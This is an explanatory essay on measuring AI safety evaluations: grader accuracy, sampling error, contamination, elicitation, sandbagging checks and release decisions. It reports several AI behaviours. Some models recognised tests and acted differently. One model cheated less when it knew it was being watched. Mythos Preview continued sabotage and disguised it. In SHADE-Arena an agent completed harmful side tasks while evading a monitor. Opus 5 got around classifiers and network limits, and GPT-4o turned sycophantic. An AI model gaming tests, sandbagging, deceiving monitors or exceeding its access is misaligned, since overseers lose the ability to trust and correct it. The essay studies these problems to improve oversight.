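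A grader's errors can greatly distort the measured failure rate. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that one small safety grader was 89 per cent accurate, with a false-negative rate of 6 per cent and a false-positive rate of 16 per cent. If those rates held on a test where the model truly failed 2 per cent of the time, the measured failure rate would be nearly 18 per cent.

Rare failures also make sensitivity hard to estimate. If experts label 200 random responses from a model that fails 2.6 per cent of the time, they will see about five failures, which is too few to tell a grader that catches 60 per cent of failures from one that catches 90. The developer can instead have experts read every response the grader flagged and a random sample of those it passed. The sample is needed because any failures the grader missed are among the responses it passed. For example, experts might read all 50 flagged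 responses out of 1,000 and confirm 21 failures, then read 200 of the 950 passes and find one more. One miss in 200 suggests about five in 950, for a total of about 26 failures. But it is also compatible with as many as 26 misses, which would put the true failure rate at 4.7 per cent.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a check of this incomplete kind. Anthropic was looking for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. An AI grader scored randomly sampled transcripts, and a researcher reviewed the grader's response wherever it had given a nonzero sandbagging score or a concern score of at least 3 out of 10. The review found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic acknowledged that the assessment could easily miss sandbagging that was subtle and that the model did not put into words.

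### Correcting the measured rate

A developer that knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can correct the measured failure rate. The responses the grader flags are either real failures or acceptable responses that it wrongly rejected.

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

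If a grader with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 97 per cent flags 5 per cent of responses, the true rate is 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6 per cent, and more than half of the flagged responses are false alarms. Statisticians published this correction in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to AI graders.

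The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. With the same grader and a measured rate of 2 per cent, the estimated true rate is about −1.3 per cent. This happens because a grader that wrongly flags 3 per cent of acceptable responses would be expected to flag 3 per cent of all responses even if the model never failed. Lee and colleagues set negative values to zero. A negative value suggests that the developer's estimate of specificity is wrong, or that the result is due to chance variation in the sample.

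The correction adds uncertainty because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for this. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. If experts had labelled 100 failures and 100 acceptable responses to validate the grader, the interval around 2.6 per cent would run from zero to about 7 per cent. With 1,000 acceptable responses instead of 100, it would run from roughly 0.5 to 5 per cent. Specificity matters so much because nearly all the responses are acceptable, so a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate a great deal.

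In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than ten percentage points. That may be narrow enough to compare how often users prefer one chatbot to another, but it is too wide to be useful for a failure rate of 2 or 3 per cent. Their results also imply that, if experts label a random sample of responses, an AI grader with 97 per cent sensitivity and specificity gives a more precise estimate than the expert labels alone only when the true failure rate is above about 3.4 per cent. Below that, the developer would do better to estimate the rate directly from the experts' labels and use the grader only to find examples.

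The method works even if the validation set and the real test contain different proportions of failures, but it assumes that the grader is equally accurate on both. If the experts validated the grader on blatant failures and the test produces subtle ones, the grader's real sensitivity will be lower than the value used in the formula.

The same problem arises when developers compare models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues that researchers must justify using one validation for several models, and warns that a small remaining bias can produce a false winner when two models are nearly tied. Suppose an old model and a new one both truly fail 2.6 per cent of the time, but the new model writes more cautiously, so the grader's false-alarm rate falls from 3 to 2 per cent. The measured failure rate then drops from 5 to 4 per cent. A developer that applies the old correction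 to both models will wrongly report that the true rate halved, from 2.6 to 1.3 per cent.

### Error from the choice of items

Even with perfect grading, a measured failure rate has sampling error, because a different set of items could have given a different result. For a failure rate *p* measured on *n* independent items, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of *p*. If a model fails on 30 of 1,000 items, the standard error is 0.54 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 1.9 to 4.1 per cent.

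Now suppose the next model fails on 20 of another 1,000 items. The rate has fallen from 3 to 2 per cent, and a press release could call that a one-third reduction. The standard error of the difference combines both samples:

√(0.03 × 0.97/1,000 + 0.02 × 0.98/1,000) ≈ 0.70 percentage points

Dividing the fall by its standard error gives *z* ≈ 1.4, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. Two equally safe models would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 15 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall from 3 to 2 per cent, the developer would need about 3,800 items for each model.

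A developer can often use fewer items if it gives both models the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired approach, in which researchers compare the models item by item. Only items that one model passes and the other fails help show which model is safer. If *b* is the number of items that only the old model fails and *c* the number that only the new model fails, then *z* is approximately (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*). The table keeps the totals at 30 and 20 failures and varies the number of items that both models fail.

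| Both models fail | Only the old model fails | Only the new model fails | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 3.2 |

The same fall from 3 to 2 per cent can thus be weak or strong evidence. Readers cannot tell which from the two percentages alone, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises developers to publish each difference between models with its standard error.

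Related items increase the standard error. A developer may reach 1,000 items by writing 100 scenarios and rewording each one ten times. A model that fails on one version will probably fail on the others, so the test provides less information than 1,000 separate scenarios would. If the results within each group of related items, called a cluster, have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for a 3 per cent failure rate rises from 0.54 to about 1.3 percentage points, as if the test had about 180 items. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, notes that standard errors that allow for clusters can be more than three times as large as those that don't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the problem by treating each question and all its paraphrases as one unit.

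The same paper cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60 per cent too small. A difference published with a *z* of 3 would then have a real *z* between 1.2 and 1.8, and might be noise.

Models can also answer the same item differently on different runs. Anthropic's guidance recommends running each item several times and averaging the scores. This reduces the error from variation between runs, but not the error from the choice of items, because running 100 scenarios ten times still tests only 100 scenarios.

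### Zero failures and the suggested minimum sizes

The standard error formula doesn't work when a model has no failures on a test, because it gives an error of zero. The developer can instead calculate the highest true failure rate that could plausibly produce that result. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 1,000 independent items is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent, so the true rate could still plausibly be as high as that. A product with a million conversations a day could then have up to about 3,000 failures a day, if its conversations resemble the test items. Ordinary conversations are usually much milder than safety test items, so the real number might be far lower, but the developer can't establish that from this test. If the grader catches only 80 per cent of failures, the limit rises to about 3,750 a day.

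Anthropic's August 2026 guidance suggests, as a rough guide, at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn evaluations and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn ones. This table shows what conclusions different numbers of items can support, assuming the items are independent and the grader makes no errors.

| Items | Highest plausible rate after zero failures | Margin of error around a measured 10% |
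|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | ±5.9 points |
| 200 | 1.5% | ±4.2 points |
| 600 | 0.5% | ±2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | ±1.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | ±0.6 points |

The suggested minimums are reasonable for finding large problems. A hundred conversations would easily distinguish a model that responds well 86 per cent of the time from one that does so 56 per cent of the time, the rates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 in Anthropic's self-harm test. The minimums are too small for detecting small differences or showing that a serious failure is rare. Reporting results by severity leaves fewer items behind each result. If 1,000 items are divided equally among five severity levels, only 200 cover the worst, and a perfect score on those would still be consistent with a failure rate of 1.5 per cent.

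Anthropic's election tests from April 2026 show both limits. The website AI Productivity reported that Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100 per cent of 600 election-related prompts and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 per cent, a difference of one prompt. In harder multi-turn tests that simulated influence operations, Opus scored 94 per cent and Sonnet 90 per cent. If each model had been tested in 100 separate conversations, that four-point gap would have a *z* of about 1. A gap of that size would need about 350 conversations per model to reach the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

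Smaller tests are useful early in development. Anthropic advises product teams building agents to start with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, because early changes tend to have large effects. If a fix raises the success rate from 30 to 60 per cent, a test of 30 tasks will probably show the improvement.

### Wording, contamination and saturation

A confidence interval covers only the sources of error included in its calculation. A larger sample won't correct for misleading test wording, questions the model has seen before, or questions that are too easy.

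According to Ryan, Anthropic warned that results can change with the order of the answer options and with whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. Some sensitivity to wording is legitimate. When Anthropic described the sandbox in Siren's system prompt, agents had new information, so it was reasonable for them to behave differently. But if a model's failure rate changes because the developer replaced "Please explain" with "Tell me", the original figure depended partly on an arbitrary choice of words. Test designers can write several versions of each item, report how much the results vary, and treat the versions as a cluster when they calculate the error.

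Ambiguous wording can also make a capable model fail. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, even though the grader checked only one location. Anthropic's guidance on agents warns that when a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts, a broken task is a more likely cause than an incapable model. A developer that overlooked such a fault in a test of dangerous capabilities would think its model was safer than it is.

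Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The model may then do well by recognising the questions. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected its system card for Opus 4.5. The company had said that the only data it trained on from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, was the public training set, but it had also trained on the public test set. The mistake did not invalidate the scores in the corrected card, which came from a semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on, but a score on the public test set would have meant little.

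A model may learn to refuse a safety test's published prompts but still answer the same requests when they are worded differently. Anthropic recommends new and varied test data. A developer can also compare results on old and newly written prompts. If a model fails 1 per cent of 1,000 published prompts and 4 per cent of 1,000 new ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (*z* is about 4.3). Contamination would explain the gap, but so would harder new prompts. To check, the developer could give both sets to a model whose training ended before the old prompts were published.

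Test answers can leak during the test as well. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the software's leftover record of earlier attempts. Each attempt should start in a clean environment. Otherwise the attempts are also not independent, so the usual standard error is wrong.

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them, which can happen quickly. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that models reached human level on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, within a year of its release in 2023. LAB-Bench, a biology test, was released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 per cent on its task of finding errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79 per cent for human experts.

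Near-identical scores at the top of a safeguard test can hide real differences between models, as they did on Anthropic's single-message self-harm test. Anthropic added harder safeguard tests for Opus 4.6, which leave more room for scores to differ. However, the new scores cannot be compared directly with the old ones unless Anthropic also runs the earlier models on the new tests.

Developers have often used low scores on capability tests to argue that a model is not dangerous. Once a model saturates a test, that argument fails, but a high score on an easy test does not prove that the model is dangerous either. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the tests of its ability to work autonomously, so Anthropic based its judgement in its February 2026 risk report mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. A survey of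 that size has a wide sampling error. Even if 16 employees chosen at random all gave the same answer, about 17 per cent of their colleagues could still disagree.

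## What a low score does and does not show

When a model scores low on a test of something dangerous, developers often argue that the model cannot or will not do it. This argument assumes that the testers tried hard enough to get the model to do it, that the test task was a good stand-in for the real harm, and that the model behaved as it would in use. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a dangerous model can get a low score, and adding more test items will not reveal the mistake.

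### How hard the testers tried

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from hacking. In one set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of memory flaws of a common type. Researchers at Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work into steps. With this scaffold, the model exploited 71 per cent of the flaws in a single attempt and 100 per cent when it had several attempts. The original score was therefore largely a measure of the first scaffold.

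A capability test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, however thorough the elicitation. A model that succeeds can do at least that much, but when a model fails, other testers or methods might still get it to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart point out that there is no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete.

How much a low score shows depends on the threat. To rule out misuse, a developer only has to get more out of the model than potential misusers could. The developer's staff have some advantages, such as access to a version without refusal training and the ability to train the model further on the dangerous task. They lose these advantages if someone publishes or steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Harm from a model acting on its own is harder to rule out, because the model might use its abilities better than any human tester can.

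A failed attempt is still evidence, and it is stronger when the testers worked harder. If experts spend a month with a version of the model that never refuses and still fail at a task, an amateur with the public version will probably fail too.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of several snapshots (copies of the model saved during training), including "helpful-only" versions without harmlessness training. For dangerous capabilities, Anthropic often reported the highest score from any snapshot. Even so, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the standard scaffold's performance on an AI research task. Anthropic also conceded that it had clearly failed to draw out the model's full ability on a test of whether the model could misbehave rarely enough to escape detection, and it had no other test of that ability ready.

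Developers can get closer to an upper bound by giving the model an unrealistic advantage. In SHADE-Arena, an agent has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a weaker model that monitors it. Opus 4.6 succeeded at both 18 per cent of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, and 46 per cent when Opus could plan in a scratchpad hidden from the monitor. Anthropic treats 46 per cent as an approximate ceiling, although it applies only to these tasks and this monitor.

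Practical problems can also lower a score. In the biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, teams reported significant trouble with the product and its tools, according to the passage thezvi quotes from the card. They might have submitted better reports without these problems.

Readers can tell how hard a developer tried to get a high score only if the developer describes what it did. The developer should report how many attempts the model had at each task, whether the score is the best or the average, what tools and scaffold the model had, and the limits on time and tokens. It should also report whether it switched off refusals and filters, because otherwise a low score may only mean that the model refused. Readers also need to know which version the developer tested and whether anyone trained it further on the task.

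It also helps to know whether scores were still rising when testing stopped. If a model's success rate rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent as the testers twice doubled its token limit, 30 per cent is clearly not the most it can achieve. If the rate stayed at 30 per cent through three doublings, more tokens alone probably would not raise it, though a better scaffold might.

### Whether the task stands in for the harm

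Developers can't let a model help build a real weapon to see whether it succeeds, so they test it on substitutes. If a model answers 60 per cent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, it will probably answer about the same share of similar questions. But real attackers aren't limited to the problems in the set, and they may try approaches that the test's designers never considered.

A low score is most informative when the test task is a necessary step towards the harm and easier than causing the harm itself. A model that can't spot errors in a routine laboratory procedure is unlikely to guide a novice through a much harder one. Anthropic calls tests of this kind "rule-out" evaluations. They stop being useful once models pass them, as Opus 4.6 largely did with the tests for AI research. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the easier ability may not appear first. If a model gains both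 abilities between two rounds of testing, the developer gets no warning.

In propensity tests, the result can depend on where the scenario begins, so a low score from one starting point may not hold for another. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes two ways AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview for sabotage. When AISI gave the model an ordinary research task, it committed no sabotage. AISI also started the model partway through tasks in which the earlier reasoning and actions leaned towards sabotage. From those starting points, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors and often disguised what it was doing.

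### Whether the model recognises the test

Even a realistic task with thorough elicitation can mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that a model's stated awareness of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run. OpenAI has since said that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Later models may therefore recognise simulations that seemed realistic to earlier ones.

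*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the finding to a laboratory called Neo Research and said the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

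Recent system cards report the same trend. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. OpenAI's November 2026 card, as quoted by thezvi, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic noted in its card for Claude Mythos 5 that models don't always mention that they have recognised a test, so it also looks for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. According to cheema, by this measure Mythos 5.2 acted on a belief that it was being tested in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

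hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, gives a figure of about 29 per cent for Mythos Preview and suggests that the model's behaviour in the other 71 per cent of scenarios is a more reliable signal. That is reasonable as far as it goes. But the most extreme scenarios may also be the easiest to recognise as tests, in which case the remaining 71 per cent would offer fewer chances to see serious misconduct.

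Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In OpenAI's study of whether agents respect warnings, by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, all six models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they mistook the warnings for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases only roughly matched the real ones and that six models is a small sample.

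An experiment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows the more worrying kind of error, where a test makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic took an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 and trained it to pursue high scores by any means, including reward hacking, which is getting a high score by cheating rather than doing the task. According to a result quoted by thezvi, the model cheated significantly less on impossible coding tasks when the setup was labelled as a test for reward hacking, and it often reasoned that not cheating was the desired behaviour. The result shows that a model with a strong tendency to cheat can hide some of that tendency when it recognises the test. It does not show that Anthropic's ordinary models do the same, because Anthropic deliberately trained this one to cheat.

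### Looking for sandbagging

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is most worrying in tests of dangerous capabilities, because developers may apply fewer safeguards to a model that scores low. Kumari reports that Anthropic's August risk report considers both models that a person told to underperform and models that choose to themselves. A model might do so to improve its chances of release or to be monitored less.

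Anthropic reviewed a random sample of 1,000 Opus 4.6 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and found no explicit sandbagging. The transcripts came from the final model, two partly trained snapshots and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each one for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, so the review could detect sandbagging only if the model left some sign of it in the text.

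Anthropic's second check looked for sandbagging in the model's scores rather than in what it wrote. A model that learned to sandbag partway through training should get worse at some tasks as training continues. Anthropic compared snapshots from different points in training on about 200 tasks and found a clear drop on eight. Three of these were chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks that later snapshots often refused, though the helpful-only version did well on them. Two were AI research tasks on which even the lowest-scoring snapshot did well, and one was a hacking task affected by a quirk in shorter contexts.

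The last two tasks, also from the weapons group, had few refusals, and Anthropic did not fully understand why the model got worse at them. After what it called a cursory investigation, it attributed the drops to harmless variation. That may well be right, but these cases most needed a thorough investigation. The method would also miss a model that had sandbagged from the first snapshot onward.

Developers can also train the model on the dangerous task itself, so that it learns to show what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work where people can supply correct examples, such as known software flaws. It would not work for an ability that humans lack, because nobody could write the examples.

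### Making tests harder to recognise

Petri is a free Anthropic tool in which one AI model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the environment of the model under test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an attempt to make these simulations more convincing. It uses Souly and colleagues' distinction between task clues and environment clues that the model is being tested. A scenario may need some task clues, such as unusual authority or access to secrets, and removing them would change what the test measures. Anthropic tried to remove environment clues that serve no purpose, such as implausible users and inconsistent tool responses.

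It added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages before the tested model sees it and requests a rewrite if the message seems unrealistic. Staff also rewrote the scenarios with specific names, more background and subtler opportunities to misbehave. On Claude models, the rewritten scenarios alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7 per cent, the classifier alone by 37.2 per cent and both together by 47.3 per cent. These are relative reductions, so a model that had recognised 40 per cent of tests would still recognise about 21 per cent with both changes.

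Most models misbehaved about as often as before. How reassuring this is depends on whether the models really recognised fewer of the tests. Anthropic counted only the cases where a model said that it was in a test, and it had no concrete evidence of how much unspoken awareness had fallen. Several models also took less action on their own initiative, apparently because they overlooked opportunities that Anthropic had buried in ordinary material. A more realistic test can therefore produce a low score simply because the model missed the opportunity to misbehave.

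Another approach is to interfere with the model's internal activity. Anthropic compared Opus 4.6's activity on prompts describing a test with its activity on prompts describing a conversation, then suppressed the difference during its behavioural audit. The model misbehaved moderately more often, mostly by cooperating with harmful requests and harmful system prompts. Suppressing unrelated patterns had much less effect. In three tests of more dramatic misconduct, including blackmail, misbehaviour stayed close to zero.

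Anthropic offered two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than its test results suggest. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. It also didn't fully remove the model's awareness of being tested. During the blackmail test, that awareness often remained in the model's internal activity even after the model had almost stopped mentioning it.

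### How much a pass should change the estimate

Misaligned models that recognise a test may behave well to pass it, which makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that, before testing, a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model is seriously misaligned, meaning that it would pursue harmful aims the developer did not intend. The test catches 90 per cent of misaligned models and never flags a sound one. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be misaligned, and 10 of those would pass along with all 900 sound ones. A model that passes therefore has a 10/910, or about 1 per cent, chance of being misaligned.

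Now suppose that misaligned models recognise the test 80 per cent of the time and behave well when they do. Of the 100 misaligned models, 80 pass because they recognise the test and 2 of the other 20 pass because the test misses them. The probability of misalignment after a pass is 82/982, or about 8 per cent. It was 10 per cent before the test, so the developer has learned very little.

| How often misaligned models recognise the test | Share of misaligned models that pass | Probability of misalignment after a pass |
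|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 1.1% |
| 42% of the time | 48% | 5.1% |
| 80% of the time | 82% | 8.4% |
| Always | 100% | 10% |

The 42 per cent row shows what would happen if a reduction like Petri's applied to the 80 per cent figure. A pass would be stronger evidence than at 80 per cent, but still much weaker than if models never recognised the test.

Running more tests helps only if a model that recognises one test might not recognise another. If a misaligned model had an independent 80 per cent chance of recognising each of ten tests, passing all ten would lower the probability of misalignment to about 1.5 per cent. If instead the same 80 per cent of misaligned models recognised every test, the probability would never fall below about 8 per cent, however many tests the developer ran.

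The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The calculation needs the rate at which misaligned models recognise tests, and such models have more reason to look for signs of one. The 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2 can't replace the 80 per cent, because it describes one model that may not be seriously misaligned. thezvi makes this objection to Anthropic's claim in the August risk report that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests. He argues that awareness undermines them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned.

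A failure is more informative than a pass. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe models that secretly changed code and helped users commit fraud in simulated workplaces. Those results show that the models can behave this way in at least some settings.

### Evidence from outside the test

Anthropic concedes much of this problem. According to Kumari, its August risk report says models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe and may understand more about how the company monitors them. Anthropic replies that it does not rely on tests alone. It plans to keep making arguments that would hold even if its tests were unrealistic, such as one based on monitoring models in actual use.

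The appendix to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists several such sources, including automated monitoring of its coding agent, checks on proposed code changes and reports from outside users. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of internal use of Claude Opus 5 found no sandbagging. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses, the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately. In all of these cases it was trying to finish a user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

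Evidence from monitoring real work is valuable because models are less likely to mistake real work for a test. How much it adds depends on whether monitoring misses the same misaligned models as the tests. Suppose monitoring would catch half of the misaligned models in the example above, and it finds no misalignment. If it is equally likely to catch models that recognised the test and models that didn't, the probability of misalignment falls from about 8 to about 4 per cent. But if the models that recognise tests also avoid the monitors, the probability stays at about 8 per cent.

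Monitoring also misses problems. According to thezvi, Anthropic uses a second filter that reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine problems. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, only in August, while assembling material for METR.

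Anthropic has also cited a new model's resemblance to earlier Claude models, which have not turned out to be dangerous, as evidence that the new one is safe. This argument is weaker when the new model is much more capable than the last. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes Anthropic as giving the argument less weight for Mythos Preview for this reason.

By the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it had raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about how models had behaved during hacking tests.

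## When an evaluation can decide a release

A developer can use an evaluation to decide a release if different results would lead to different decisions, the evaluation is ready in time, and the developer has decided beforehand how to respond to each result. A test with good items, accurate graders and a small margin of error can still be useless for this purpose.

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Tuesday whatever a new biology test shows. The test may teach the staff a lot about the model, but it won't affect the launch. It could affect the launch if the managers had agreed to add a filter if the model scored above 40 per cent. They would need the score by Monday, since a score that arrives on Thursday can only help them decide whether to withdraw the model. They would also need to agree on the limit before seeing the score, because managers who already know that the model scored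 45 per cent will easily find reasons to set it at 50.

Evaluations are difficult to time when models change quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded on 5 November 2026 that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by that date. This conclusion came 16 weeks after 15 July and four days before Anthropic released its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, so it could inform later decisions but not the ones Anthropic made in July.

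Developers can also allow more time for testing before a release. Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at Anthropic, said the company had tested Mythos 5.2 and its twin, Fable 5.2, for longer and with new types of evaluation, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Longer testing improves a release decision only if the added results could change it.

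### A release that the tests could not stop

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans.

In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI said that the update had done well in offline tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company went ahead because users seemed to like the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

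A larger A/B test would not have helped, because people often like to hear that they are right and so can react better to a more sycophantic model. The training also favoured sycophancy. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

The testers' unease was the best warning OpenAI had, but the company had not decided in advance how to respond to such a warning. It later said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. Under this policy a tester's remark can stop a release, but someone still has to judge how much unease justifies stopping it.

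OpenAI could limit the damage because it ran the model on its own servers and could replace it within days. That is a reason to accept somewhat weaker evidence before releasing a hosted chatbot than before publishing a model's weights, which can't be taken back. But being able to replace a model offers little protection when a single answer, such as working instructions for a weapon, could do lasting harm.

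### Working from the decision to the test

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that designers start with the decision and then choose what to test. Its authors work at Pattern Labs, which tests AI models for security risks. In their cybersecurity example, a decision-maker is deciding whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

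The designers first ask who will use the results and how. In the example, experts will study the results and decide whether to allow deployment in a single jurisdiction for the next year. These details affect the design. Experts can interpret long records of what the model did, whereas an automatic verdict would need a single score and a very reliable grader.

The designers next write a threat model, which describes who might use the system to do harm and how. They then derive risk scenarios from it by adding specifics such as the target and the time available. The limits on the decision can rule out some scenarios. For example, a jurisdiction without nuclear plants needs no nuclear scenario. Gekker and colleagues narrow the example to insiders, who are developers working for the infrastructure's operators.

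The designers then ask which abilities would make a critical difference to these attackers. An insider can already program and knows the employer's systems, so a test of general programming, or of finding public information about the target, would show little about how much danger the AI adds. Gekker and colleagues give priority to abilities that remove a bottleneck, handle the hardest part of an attack or let the attacker operate on a much larger scale. They choose lateral movement, which means moving from one computer in a network to more important ones while keeping the ability to run malicious code.

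Finally, the designers set the level at which the ability becomes dangerous. Malicious code that basic security products would stop is unlikely to do much damage on a monitored network. So one possible threshold is that the system can write malicious code and move through the network from inside with a high probability of avoiding detection by standard security products.

Gekker and colleagues want thresholds that are reasonably easy to measure and closely tied to the threat. They also want experts who see the results to agree on whether the model has exceeded the threshold. Disputes about where to set the threshold are best settled during the design phase, because they do much more damage once the results are in.

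To test for this threshold, the developer could give the model an ordinary employee's account on a simulated network with standard security products, and ask it to reach a control computer. If the model gets 50 attempts, for example, the developer could commit to a table like this one (the numbers are invented).

| Undetected successes in 50 attempts | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Release with ordinary monitoring |
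| 1 to 4 | Hold the release and repeat the test with better tools and more attempts |
| 5 or more | Release only with filters on network attacks, or only to verified security teams |

A model whose true success rate is 10 per cent would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of landing in the top row and about a 43 per cent chance of landing in the middle row, which is intended for such models. Even a top-row result of no successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 6 per cent. A developer that considers 6 per cent too dangerous has to run more attempts.

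The decision also helps designers settle questions about realism. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can find new software flaws, so they give it flawed code and hide text that it can reach only by exploiting the flaw. Even if the flaw is not in the training data, the model may find it documented online, but cutting off internet access makes the test less like a real attack. Designers should allow access if they are worried about insiders using published flaws, and cut it off if they are worried about large numbers of newly discovered ones.

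Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their guidelines experimentally. The method also carries a risk, because a model could pass a suite built around insiders and still be very useful to outsiders. Gekker and colleagues concede that designers often can't list every threat beforehand, and advise them to keep revising the list. But a developer that follows the steps will at least know which threats its test doesn't cover.

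### Ruling a danger out and establishing it

The simulated network would take weeks to build. The developer could first try the model on a few exercises from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. If the model can't get from one undefended computer to another, even after a serious effort to bring out its ability, it is very unlikely to cross a monitored network, and an afternoon of testing might be enough to rule out the danger.

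If the model succeeds, the developer would need the full simulation, or an uplift study with real people, to establish the danger. A test meant to rule out a danger should err toward false alarms, because a false alarm only leads to another test, while a missed danger is not investigated further. A test meant to establish a danger needs more protection against false alarms, because its result may deprive legitimate users of a useful product.

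A developer can also skip the expensive test and apply the safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 5, saying in the system card that it would "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities, the level of its framework that concerns making known chemical and biological weapons. This wording commits the company to the safeguards without claiming proof that the model can help make such weapons. The choice is sensible when applying the safeguards is less of a burden than finding out for certain whether the model has the capabilities.

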